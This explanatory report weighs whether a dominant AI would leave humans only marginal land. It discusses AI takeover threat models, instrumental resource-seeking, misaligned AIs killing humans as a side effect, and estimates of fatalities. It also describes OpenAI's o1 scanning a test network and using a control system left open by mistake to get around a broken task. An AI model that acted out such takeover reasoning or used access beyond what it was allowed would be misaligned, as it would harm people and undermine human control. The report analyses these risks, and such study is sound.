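# Whether dominant AI would leave humans only marginal land

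## What it would mean for humans to be left with marginal land

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people can, including inventing, governing and fighting. Machines, or whoever directs them, could then hold most of the wealth and power on Earth. People disagree about what would happen to everyone else. Some expect human extinction. Others expect permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but never again control most of the world's resources. Others think humans would keep their property and live off it, perhaps with separate zones for humans and machines, as the physicist Max Tegmark has described. Still others think competition would slowly push humans off all the valuable land, without anyone needing to attack them.

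Several of these views allow that humans could end up on marginal land, meaning land so poor or remote that using it earns little or nothing above the cost. Deserts, high mountains and tundra are the usual examples, and few people live there today. If machines dominated the world, people might live in such places because the machines had no use for the land.

The British science-fiction writer Brian Aldiss imagines life on the machines' terms in "Neanderthal Planet", a story in *Intangibles S.A*, the Spanish edition of a collection from 1969. It is set around a Manhattan that belongs to small flying automata. A nuclear war has left humanity nearly extinct, and the machines have taken some 19,940 survivors from the American East Coast into what everybody calls the zoo. The machines mostly ignore them. The zoo isn't cruel, and people live in roomy flats, drink synthetic coffee on their terraces,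 and look after the lions, camels and elephants that the machines have rounded up.

But the people cannot leave. When a writer named Anderson escapes, the machines hunt him for seven days, find him hiding among scrapped robots, paralyse him and carry him away in a net. He later complains that they see man as one more animal in the zoo, and a senior machine answers that they respect humans as their ancestors. At the end the automata abandon Earth for another realm of physics, and people wander out over an almost empty continent whose resources earlier humans had nearly used up.

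Jerry Kaplan, who wrote *Humans Need Not Apply*, has imagined machines that farm humans or keep them on a reserve, much as people protect chimpanzees. Snyder (2015) reports in *Apple's co-founder* that Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, told a conference that hundreds of years from now robots would probably treat humans rather as people treat dogs, and that this would turn out well for humans.

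### The possible outcomes

A zoo, a reserve and a kennel each have an owner who can change the rules. A family that holds a farm under law has rights of its own, even if its material standard of living is the same. To distinguish such cases, it helps to ask who decides, whether people can leave, and whether anyone can revoke the arrangement. In the table, "rulers" means whoever directs the machines.

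| Outcome | What happens | Who decides | Can humans leave? | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No humans remain | The rulers, on purpose or as a side effect of what they build | Nobody is left to leave | Nobody can reverse it |
| Survival in shelters | Small groups hold out in bunkers or remote spots without permission | The people in hiding, and the rulers so long as they do not bother to look | Only into territory that the rulers control | There is no grant, but the rulers can break in |
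| Survival as software | Machines store or run copies of human minds | Whoever owns the computers | Only if the owner sends the copy elsewhere | Yes, by deleting the copy or switching it off |
| A reserve | The rulers set land aside for humans | The rulers | Only with the rulers' permission | Yes, whenever the rulers change their minds |
| Ownership under law | Humans hold title to land and can use, rent or sell it | The owners, within rules that courts and police enforce | Yes, and they can sell up first | Only by changing the law or breaking it |
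| Slow displacement | Humans sell up, or can no longer pay, and move to poorer land | No single party; many buyers and sellers | Yes, but only to places they can afford | There is no grant, and each rise in prices can push people further |

Humans could go extinct without anyone wanting them dead. Machines would kill people if they covered the farmland with factories or heated the air with their waste. Survival as software is harder to classify, since people disagree about whether a running copy of someone's brain would be that person, or a person at all. It belongs in the list because it needs so little land. A rack of computers and some electricity could hold a population that would otherwise need a country.

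The difference between a reserve and ownership is less firm than the table suggests. Owners can refuse to sell their land, a right that residents of a reserve lack. But that right protects owners only if it is enforced. If the rulers control the courts and the police, human owners depend on the rulers to keep obeying their own laws, and the rulers could expropriate the land (take it without consent or fair payment) at any time. In practice, the difference between the two cases depends on how much the rulers would lose by breaking the law. They might lose a lot if they rely on the same law to settle disputes among themselves, or they might lose almost nothing.

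Slow displacement is the hardest outcome for the people affected to notice, because every step can be legal and even welcome. A family might sell its farm for what looks like a very good price, live on the money for some years, and then find that food and rent have risen faster than its savings. It has to move somewhere cheaper, even though no one forced it out.

These outcomes can also follow one another. For example, the rulers might keep a reserve for a century and then clear it. "Human territory" is therefore a useful neutral term for any area that humans still hold, whether the law protects it, the rulers allow it, or the rulers have neglected to take it. Humans could end up with marginal land in any of these ways.

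### Marginal land and opportunity cost

Suppose two fields of the same size are farmed with the same work and seed, which cost as much each year as 90 sacks of grain are worth. One field yields 100 sacks a year and the other yields 90. The poorer field is marginal, meaning that a farmer who works it only recovers his costs. The better field leaves 10 sacks over, so a farmer would pay up to 10 sacks a year in rent for it. David Ricardo, the English economist who worked out this theory of rent in the early nineteenth century, used similar figures.

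Now suppose that someone stronger than the farmers could take either field. He would give up 10 sacks a year by leaving the better field alone, and nothing by leaving the poorer one. Economists call what he gives up an opportunity cost. For human territory, it is what the rulers give up by leaving a resource to humans instead of using it themselves. The hope that humans would at least keep the bad land rests on this arithmetic, since the rulers wouldn't have to be kind to leave alone land that is worth nothing to them.

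Land does not always stay marginal. If better tools cut the cost of farming from 90 sacks to 80, the poorer field earns 10 sacks a year instead of nothing. The soil hasn't changed, but leaving the field alone now means giving up those 10 sacks. Rising demand can have the same effect. When ethanol makers bought more corn and pushed up its price, some marginal American land became profitable to farm.

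Machines would also value land differently than farmers do, because they would have no use for wheat. They would presumably want sunlight, minerals, cooling and room to build. A desert that is almost worthless to a farmer might therefore be ideal for solar panels, while a wet green hillside might be more useful to sheep farmers than to machines. "Marginal" here must mean marginal to the machines in charge, which could help or hurt people. Humans would need land that those machines can do without and that can still feed the people living on it. It is not obvious that much land meets both conditions, or that the same land would continue to meet them.

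Whether free land can support a family also matters to people who never set foot on it. Ricardo noticed that a worker need not accept a wage below what he could grow for himself on the best free land, because he could leave and farm it. Free land therefore sets a floor on the wages everyone can bargain for, but only if it can support a family, which a salt flat cannot.

### How machines might come to dominate, and who would rule

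Most of the darker forecasts start from a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and engineering. Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals line by line. They set it tasks, score the results and adjust the system repeatedly until it scores well. An AI can score well in training and still have picked up goals its developers did not intend, much as a school that rewards high marks may get pupils who are good at cheating. Such an AI is called misaligned. A misaligned AI would gain control of people's land only if there were also a takeover, in which AIs seize nearly all power without human consent.

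No AI holds such power today. As of October 2026, the strongest systems can do software work that would take a skilled person many hours and help settle research problems in mathematics. But they run on computers that companies own, and people still set the priorities for their work.

Industrial expansion would make land scarce after a takeover, as machine-run factories, power plants and computers spread rapidly, first on Earth and then in space. This growth would compound, since robots can build the factories that build more robots. As an illustration, a machine economy that started on one square kilometre and doubled its area every year would cover all of Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometres of land in a little over 27 years. Two years before the end, three-quarters of the land would still be free. Limits on heat disposal, materials and much else would slow real growth, and the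 machines might move into space long before they had filled the deserts. Still, the example shows why empty land at the time of a takeover is weak evidence that the land would stay empty.

Much depends on whether power ends up with one AI, many AIs, or a few people who command AIs.

A single dominant AI could decide the fate of humans once and keep to that decision. No rival would punish it for leaving land unused, and nobody else could make it keep a promise. The outcome would depend almost entirely on its own goals, which is reassuring only if those goals include humans in some way.

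If many AIs compete, perhaps no one would decide which land humans keep. An AI that left good land to humans might fall behind another that built on it, so even widespread goodwill might not keep that land for humans. But AIs that trade with each other may need secure property and courts, and the same rules might protect humans. Writers on this subject disagree about whether competition among AIs would endanger human owners or protect them.

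In the remaining case, a government, a company's leadership or a small clique could control AI systems that did exactly as they were told, and use them so that it no longer needed everybody else's labour, taxes or consent. This would require neither misalignment nor a takeover by AIs. Such rulers would have ordinary human motives: affection for some people, contempt for others, fear of revolt, a desire for coastal land. They might treat their own compatriots well and force strangers off good land. Unless they found a way to avoid death, keeping their promises would eventually fall to successors who had not made them. So a technical method for making AIs obedient would not, by itself, settle where most people get to live.

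### What rulers would gain and lose by sparing humans

Thinkers from economics, engineering, history and the study of AI argue about this question, and they often talk past each other. This report uses one comparison to sort their arguments and put them in common terms. The comparison is the report's own, so none of these thinkers should be held responsible for it.

The rulers spare humans if the reasons to spare them together outweigh the reasons to remove them. The reasons to spare them are what humans produce that the rulers want, how much the rulers care about them, and the resources it would take to attack them. The reasons to remove them are the value of their land to the rulers, the resources it takes to guard them, and the danger they pose, for instance by sabotage or by building a rival AI.

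"Neanderthal Planet" fits the scheme quite well. The humans produce almost nothing except a short story by Anderson, which the machines badly want to understand. The machines care about the humans somewhat, as ancestors. Guarding them takes few resources, and they pose little danger because their best weapon is a coffee cup. According to Snyder's report, Wozniak's optimism rests almost entirely on care. Wozniak thinks robots would be clever enough to know that they must preserve nature, and that humans are part of nature.

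The comparison works best on one piece of land at a time. Suppose humans live in a fertile valley and on a bare plateau. In each place, measured in a common unit, their products are worth 1 a year to the rulers, and the rulers' care for them is worth 3. The rulers lose 1 a year to guarding them and another 1 to the danger they pose. If the rulers could get 10 a year from the valley and 1 from the plateau by taking the land, they would also lose that amount by sparing the people there. Leaving aside the resources an attack would use, sparing the valley people would therefore bring a gain of 4 and a loss of 12, while sparing the plateau people would bring a gain of 4 and a loss of 3. The rulers would clear the valley and leave the plateau alone, so humans would keep only the marginal land.

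An attack uses up the rulers' resources once, whereas the land they gain yields resources every year. If clearing the valley takes 40 units and gains them 8 a year, they recover what they spent after five years. Human resistance might therefore deter rulers in a hurry, but it would hardly matter to a patient ruler with thousands of years ahead of it.

It also matters what the rulers care about. Rulers who only want humans to go on existing can move the valley people up to the plateau and lose nothing they value, provided the plateau can feed them. For the people to be secure in the valley, the rulers would have to care about what they want or about their rights to the place, and that is much more to hope for from a machine.

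These factors also change over time. Industrial expansion would tend to raise the value of land and reduce the resources needed for an attack, and it would probably reduce the value of what humans produce. If the AIs found better land in space, the value of land on Earth might fall instead, as it does for Aldiss's automata when they leave. With many competing AIs, there may be no single ruler to weigh these factors, and each AI would weigh them for the land it wanted. Wherever the law still held, it would consider the purchase price instead of the resources needed for an attack.

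## The view that a dominant AI would leave humans no land at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, in the deserts as well as in the cities. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They make their case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They are very confident but not certain. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leadership put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die" at a friend who is about to drink poison. They think that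 is the right thing to shout even if a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him.

On this view, a capable AI would try to get more matter and energy, because they help with almost any goal. It would use even the places it had no preference about, including the places people live in and need to stay alive. The AI would not have to hate people to do this. As Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking, when AIs care nothing for people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect."

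### Why an AI would keep wanting more

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers, might use up the Earth to build computers that search for a proof. The request doesn't mention the Earth, but more computers would improve the odds of finding a proof, and computers take matter and energy to build and run. The same holds for an AI asked to cure cancer or make paperclips. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly all highly capable AIs would have such reasons to gather resources and protect themselves, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the idea "instrumental convergence". An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as most people pursue money.

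Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives several reasons to doubt that an AI would stop after using a few power stations' worth of energy. The simplest is commercial. If a company built an AI that went into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can solve very hard problems, and Yudkowsky thinks that training an AI to do this also trains it to be tenacious.

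His example is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Testers told o1 to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret. This is decent evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence of limitless appetite, because o1's goal was to get one short text and it had nothing more to gain after that.

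Yudkowsky gives further arguments that an AI would want ever more resources. An AI that only wanted a "good enough" result might still build a helper that wanted the best possible one, since that would be an easy way to get a good enough result. And if training gave an AI a hundred different goals, it would still want more energy if just one of them could always be served slightly better with more.

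### Using the places where people live

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an indifferent AI would collect the Earth's energy as well as the Sun's, provided the Earth held more energy than it would take to collect. The AI could get far more energy from the Sun than from the Earth's surface, and it could mine uninhabited asteroids, but Soares replies that it would not have to choose between those sources and the Earth.

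Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on an average square metre contain roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy. Burning everything that lives on a patch of ground would therefore yield about ten days of its sunlight at once. That is a small gain in the long run, but Soares thinks even a small head start could matter to an AI racing to reach distant galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

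Even if the AI had no interest in burning living things, they would die if it built a Dyson swarm, a vast set of solar collectors that captures most of the Sun's light, because the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with much of Soares's post, commented under it that he found it more plausible that people would die because fast-growing industry wrecked the climate. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels and launches probes into space, as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. They also compare the human position to that of orangutans, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Most people wish orangutans well, yet people clear their forests because they want the land.

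If this is right, bad land offers little protection. Ricardo's poorer field stayed free because a farmer gained nothing by working it. Machines that built their own solar panels could gain something from nearly any sunny place, and even a small gain would be enough, because an AI indifferent to humans would not weigh the harm to them against it. People on poor land would also still need sunlight, breathable air and bearable temperatures, and distant machines could deprive them of all three without taking the land.

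### The argument as mathematics

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote their paper to make this reasoning precise. Their model divides the universe into *n* regions, and each region *i* has a state *sᵢ* at any moment. A single agent, which represents the AI, holds resources such as energy or materials, and the model can also treat technology as a resource. At every step the agent divides resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The action changes the region's state and may use up or produce resources.

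When the agent finally stops, it scores the universe by adding up how much it values the state of each region:

*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent follows whichever possible plan leads to the highest total. It is "indifferent" to region *i* if *Uᵢ* has the same value whatever state the region is in. For example, an agent indifferent to France assigns the same value to a France full of people as to a France full of solar panels.

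The argument depends mainly on the concept of a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that always returns the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make and later return more than that.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about when the agent will draw resources from a region:

1. Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that one of the agent's best plans leaves idle. Then at least one best plan draws resources from the region.
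2. Suppose also that the extra resources would let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it ever could without them. Then every best plan draws resources from the region.
3. Suppose the agent does care about the region, but the gap between the region's best and worst states is worth at most Δ*u* to it. If the extra resources would raise the score elsewhere by more than Δ*u*, every best plan still draws resources from the region.

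Under Theorem 1, the agent would lose nothing by taking from the region, but it has no reason to, since another plan that left the region alone might be just as good. Under Theorem 2, it does have a reason. Theorem 3 is the most interesting for human territory, and the valley and plateau from the previous section illustrate it. If the rulers' care, worth 3 in each place, were the only reason to spare anyone, Theorem 3 would apply to the valley, where they could gain 10, but not to the plateau, where they could gain only 1. If they did not care at all, Theorem 2 would apply to both places.

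The paper also contains a toy example, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of *m* bits. A bit can be 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives more weight to some regions than to others.

If humans live in a region to which the agent gives no weight, and the other regions start with at least *m* zeros between them, every best plan burns all the bits in the human region, or all but one. If the agent gives the human region some weight, it still turns bits there into 1s or burns them for energy until at most one 0 remains. Humans who liked the old arrangement of 0s and 1s would lose it in both cases. An AI that cared about a human territory might likewise rebuild it to suit its own preferences,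 which is not what most people hope for when they imagine a reserve.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems are correct, but they do not prove that humanity would go extinct. "Drawing resources" from a region could mean taking one shipload of ore, or even trading with the people who live there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this, and expect an agent to trade as long as trade yields more than force. They argue that an AI much stronger than humanity would have better options, such as filling the region with robotic laboratories that the inhabitants could not stop. They do not derive this claim about the AI's abilities from the model.

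The paper also lists some of the model's limits. The agent can always work out its best plan, which no real system can do. It stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model handles the agent's own survival awkwardly. The model also deals poorly with several powerful agents competing for the same resources, so it offers little guidance about a world in which many AIs hold power.

The most important assumption is that the agent doesn't care about the human region, or cares less than it stands to gain. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, focuses on this assumption in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He observes that everyone already knew an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly, just as he grinds up coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. The claim that AIs would lack that concern still needs an argument.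 In the Bit Universe, the weight on the human region is set outside the model, presumably by the agent's designers, and Thorstad sees no reason why they would choose a low one.

Thorstad is right about the mathematics. But real developers have no such number to set, and Yudkowsky and Soares think training will produce strange preferences. They compare it to evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener that contains no energy. The analogy is weaker, as Kraus points out, because evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run clever tests and make changes. The case for indifference therefore depends on how well developers can shape an AI's preferences, which a theorem about regions and resources can't settle.

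In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) examines the wider claim that power is useful for many different goals. He finds at least some truth in it but warns that it might be of limited use for predicting what AIs will do.

### Bernard Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky wrote his sunlight essay against the view of some people that humans would be safe because the Solar System is so large. The physicist Frank Tipler, for example, has argued that resources are abundant enough for powerful AIs to leave humanity alone.

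The Earth intercepts only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its Dyson swarm to keep the Earth lit would give up that share of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77.18, which is the same share of the $170 billion fortune Yudkowsky attributes to him. Arnault would not miss the money, but a person who asked for it could not count on getting it.

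The analogy shows that a low cost doesn't give someone a motive to pay it. Arnault's wealth means he could pay $77, but predicting that he would requires knowing something else about him. Spending at random wouldn't make the payment much more likely. If he spent his whole fortune $77 at a time on whatever came to mind, he would run out after a little over two billion purchases, out of far more things he could buy.

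The analogy cannot show that an AI would have no motive to spare humans. Arnault spends plenty of money on things he likes, and rich people sometimes give money to strangers. Yudkowsky says that he is making only the narrow point, and that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to. Someone who expects an AI to be mildly fond of humans can therefore accept every number in the essay and still expect the Earth to get its sunlight.

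Yudkowsky agrees that the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about humans. If it did, he adds, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people would need 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. He is criticizing people who rely on the size of space to argue that an AI would spare humans. But his figures also show that an AI would need to care only a little for keeping humans alive to be worth the energy.

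Yudkowsky likens the idea that humans could trade for their sunlight to a plan to get $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo. Arnault might like the Oreo, but he can buy one for less elsewhere, and an AI could presumably use its own machines to make whatever humans make with fewer resources. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* is more hopeful about trade between the strong and the weak, arguing that ants could do many jobs worth trading for, such as cleaning pipes. Soares, partly in response to that essay, thinks a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needed no payment.

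### The danger that humans would build a rival

Soares has a separate argument that doesn't depend on the land having any value. Humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be able to resist the first even if humans alone could not. The first would therefore have a reason to stop them from building it.

Soares thinks that a dominant AI would find it much easier to take humans apart for materials than to watch them forever. He asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" The surveillance would have to cover everyone and catch every secret project, while some of the people being watched tried to defeat it.

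This argument gives more weight to two factors in the earlier comparison, the danger humans pose and the resources needed to guard them. Even if the machines had no use for a salt flat, they might fear the people living there. The argument also counts against hiding in bunkers, since an AI worried about rivals would have a reason to search for them.

The strength of the rival-builder argument depends on how hard humans would be to guard. Christiano replied that a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely for less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on Soares's post thought that several superintelligent guards for every person would use little energy compared with what human bodies need. An AI that had taken over could also remove the chip factories and data centres that people would need to build a rival superintelligence.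 The argument is therefore most persuasive for the period just after a takeover, when people might still have the equipment and the AI might not yet have secured its position. Even a short period would be enough for the argument to matter, because human extinction would be permanent.

### Why there are still horses

People often object to Soares that cows are still plentiful even though humans dominate the Earth. He replies that humans don't yet know how to turn a cow's atoms into something they want more than a cow. Companies are trying to grow meat without cattle, and if they succeed, he expects cow numbers to collapse as horse numbers did after the car arrived.

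Soares acknowledges that some horses outlived their economic usefulness, and says they survived because some people enjoy having horses around. He takes this as support for his view. He thinks humans would be safe if developers could make an AI that enjoyed having humans around more than it enjoyed anything it could make from their atoms, but he doubts that anyone knows how to do that.

An AI might also value something that humans happen to provide. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people make many car wheels, but the AI could get more symmetry by turning people into something else. Even if it valued human symmetry specifically, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using as few resources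 as possible.

Chickens are a warning that being useful can keep a species in existence without giving it a decent life. People keep them in enormous numbers because nothing else lays eggs so cheaply. Farmers who cared mainly about output put them in miserable conditions, and breeders produced meat birds with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to proposals for an AI that values truth or beauty, arguing that free and healthy people are not the most efficient way to produce either.

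### The objection that an AI might care a little

All of this assumes that the AI cares nothing, or almost nothing, for humans. Christiano's main objection is that the whole argument depends on this assumption. Leaving humans alive would take such a tiny share of an AI's resources that even a very slight preference for their survival could lead it to spare them. He sees many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it.

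Soares answered that he had written the post only to explain what an utterly indifferent AI would do. Separately, he thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of getting its goals right. Yudkowsky gave the same answer in a follow-up interview with the podcast *Bankless*. He agreed that a very tiny amount of care would be enough to spare people, but compared instilling that care to writing a computer system that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

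In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, he and Soares add that an AI could care in the wrong way. It might preserve an edited version of humanity that it found more agreeable, as kind people might edit the parasites out of nature. It might save space by scanning everyone's brain and running the copies on an isolated cluster of computers. They think a future in which an AI keeps some happy humans in a terrarium is a narrow and unlikely outcome. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares was a little less firm in ruling out some kind of survival. He said he was not arguing with high confidence that humanity would not get a small future, perhaps on a spare asteroid turned into a computer or in a zoo run by aliens.

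## The view that humans would survive on a very small share

Someone can think that an AI takeover is likely and would be terrible, yet still expect many people to survive it. This hope rests on Paul Christiano's objection to Soares that sparing people would take so few resources that an AI might do it even if it cared about them only slightly. In the same comment, he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion.

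An AI that spared people would mainly lose time. Christiano guessed that keeping the climate fit for them would slow its industrial expansion by closer to a month than a year. To show how small a trillionth is, he noted that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year in total. People would gladly spend far more than that on preserving nature, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

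In his exchange with Soares, reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, Christiano gives a takeover roughly a 50% chance of killing billions of people and objects to estimates near 100%. He thinks people would most likely die because warring AIs needed to grow quickly or grab resources. People might also die because a fairly weak AI carried out threats to win, or because an AI wanted something incompatible with human life, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. He considers death from pure indifference possible but less likely than any of these.

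### Three ways a takeover could kill people

Ryan Greenblatt tried to quantify this position in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation. He guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all living people, on average across the ways it might go, and cause extinction about a quarter of the time. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He first wrote them because he disagreed with someone who thought extinction much less likely, although most readers know them as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares.

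His definitions affect the numbers. He does not count it as a takeover if AIs buy their power from humans and largely keep their side of the deals. He counts people as dead if they are changed without informed consent in a way they would consider about as bad as dying. An AI that rewired everyone's brains to make them approve of it would count as having killed everyone. Copying a person into software counts as death only if that person would still object after thinking it over. Extinction means the takeover leaves no human alive within 300 years.

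People might die in the takeover itself. Killing many people could help an AI win or keep power, and failed attempts by other AIs could kill many more. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI is weak, since a weak AI has more to fear from people. An AI that took control gradually might gain nothing by killing, and might even want human allies for a while. In the discussion of his notes, Greenblatt is somewhat reassured that human coups usually kill a small fraction of a country's population. Commenters replied that coup leaders want living subjects to rule, whereas an AI would not need any.

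Industrial expansion could kill the people who survived the takeover, for instance by boiling the oceans. Greenblatt agrees with Soares that this expansion would kill everyone if the AIs held all the power and had no reason to prevent it.

The last cause is an active wish to kill or remake people. AI training data is full of material about humans, so an AI might develop preferences about humans in particular, and some of those could be horrible. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people alive at the time.

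A very slight motive to spare humans would protect them mainly from industrial expansion. An AI willing to devote a billionth of its resources to people might delay its expansion by a month to spare them, but it would not accept a noticeably higher chance of losing a war.

### When a slight motive would not be enough

Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive. He gives three reasons why such a motive might not be enough, and puts the chance of that at 20%.

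The AI might be so impatient that it would lose far more than a millionth of everything it wanted by waiting a month. In that case, a slight motive would not make it wait. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from rewards far in the future and more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

Several AIs might race to build industry and be unable to agree on a truce. Any one of them that protected people might then lose a large share of what it could have had, even though the loss to all of them together would be tiny.

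An AI with a slight preference for keeping humans alive might also never act on it. A construction firm can sincerely prefer that nobody crush the primroses beside its site and still not pay anyone to fence them off. People and organisations are bad at acting on slight preferences unrelated to their main work, because even a small task takes some attention and planning. Greenblatt thinks that AIs rebuilding a planet might do better, and he considers this failure plausible but unlikely.

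### How the estimate adds up

Greenblatt sees an 85% chance that AI has at least a slight motive to keep humans alive and an 80% chance that this motive is enough. Together these give 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He also sees a 30% chance of a large motive, meaning a willingness to spend more than a thousandth of all resources on keeping humans alive. A large motive would overcome most of the reasons for failure, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the result to about 72%. Some AIs might not want rapid industrial expansion, which makes survival slightly more likely. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The split between extinction and lesser disasters is a further guess, because the inputs do not determine it.

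| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | Kills about 30% of people on average, counting the cases of extinction |
| An active wish to kill or remake people | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | Kills about 25% of people on average in those cases |

If the three causes were independent, humanity would avoid extinction in about 78% of takeovers (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), leaving a 22% chance of extinction, close to Greenblatt's rounded 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the total to his 50%.

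These figures are judgements. No one has observed an AI takeover, and no experiment produced the 85%, on which the result depends heavily. If the chance of a slight motive were 40% and the rest of the calculation stayed the same, the motive would be present and sufficient only 34% of the time. Industrial expansion would then kill a large fraction of humanity in most takeovers.

Greenblatt has since become somewhat more pessimistic. In a comment under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he raises his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and puts the chance of something like extinction at perhaps 25%. He doesn't think disagreements of this size should change what people do about AI. Even if everyone survived, humans would have lost control of nearly all the resources they might have had.

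Another commenter argues that an AI that cared slightly about humans might still leave them nothing. The reachable universe contains around four billion galaxies, so a billionth of it is four galaxies. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. The AI might likewise use all four galaxies for its main goal instead of leaving them to humans.

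Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of preference, one that would make an AI willing to give up a fixed, tiny share of its resources for people however rich it became. He compares this to most humans' refusal to kill a planet of aliens to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would not keep humans. His 85% therefore requires both that an AI would see some value in humans, or in being compensated for sparing them, and that it would not let this value be outweighed by everything else the same resources could do.

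### Earth, a shelter or a computer

Survival could mean very different things, depending on how much of its resources the AI was willing to give up. In the most generous outcome Greenblatt considers, the AI would preserve the Earth by avoiding catastrophic damage to the environment and doing more of its building in space. He thinks this would probably still take less than a billionth of its resources. In the comments, he estimates that the resulting delay would be under three years, and probably under one.

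The AI would give up less by saving the people but not the planet. It could expand until it had enough industry to build shelters, move everyone into them, and then let the oceans boil. It would have to pause while it rounded people up, which Greenblatt thinks would probably take less than a month and almost certainly less than a year.

Scanning people's brains and keeping them only as software would use the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total according to the notes. But Greenblatt says in the comments that the delay would be much the same as for shelters, since the AI would have to round people up to scan them too. If scanning saves hardly any time, an AI with some respect for people's wishes has little reason to force it on those who would rather keep their bodies. In his exchange with Soares, Christiano says he thinks it matters at a trillionth whether people survive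 only as stored brain scans, but at a billionth he doesn't think they would have to die at all.

Only a preserved Earth clearly offers people a territory, and even then its size is unsettled, because an AI might protect the climate and still put its factories in every fertile valley. A shelter would technically count as human territory, but the people inside could not survive outside it, and they would depend on machines they did not control for air and food. People who existed only as software would have no land, since the ground under their computers would belong to whoever ran the computers.

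Humans would be confined to marginal land only if the AI was willing to protect the planet's air and water but not to give up its best sites. Boiling oceans would make all land deadly, and preventing that would keep fertile land habitable too.

The survivors' stay in the shelters need not be permanent. Once the rush to expand was over, perhaps after a few decades, Greenblatt thinks the AI could give them a star and lose far less than it had lost to the early delay. With four billion galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, one star is about one part in 400 billion billion. The survivors might one day have far more room than humanity has now, if the AI still cared about them.

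### Payment from outside

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still spare them because someone else would reward it for doing so. When a commenter asked Greenblatt how much of his optimism came from this kind of trade, he answered perhaps 60%, with the other 40% coming from the AI's own care for humans.

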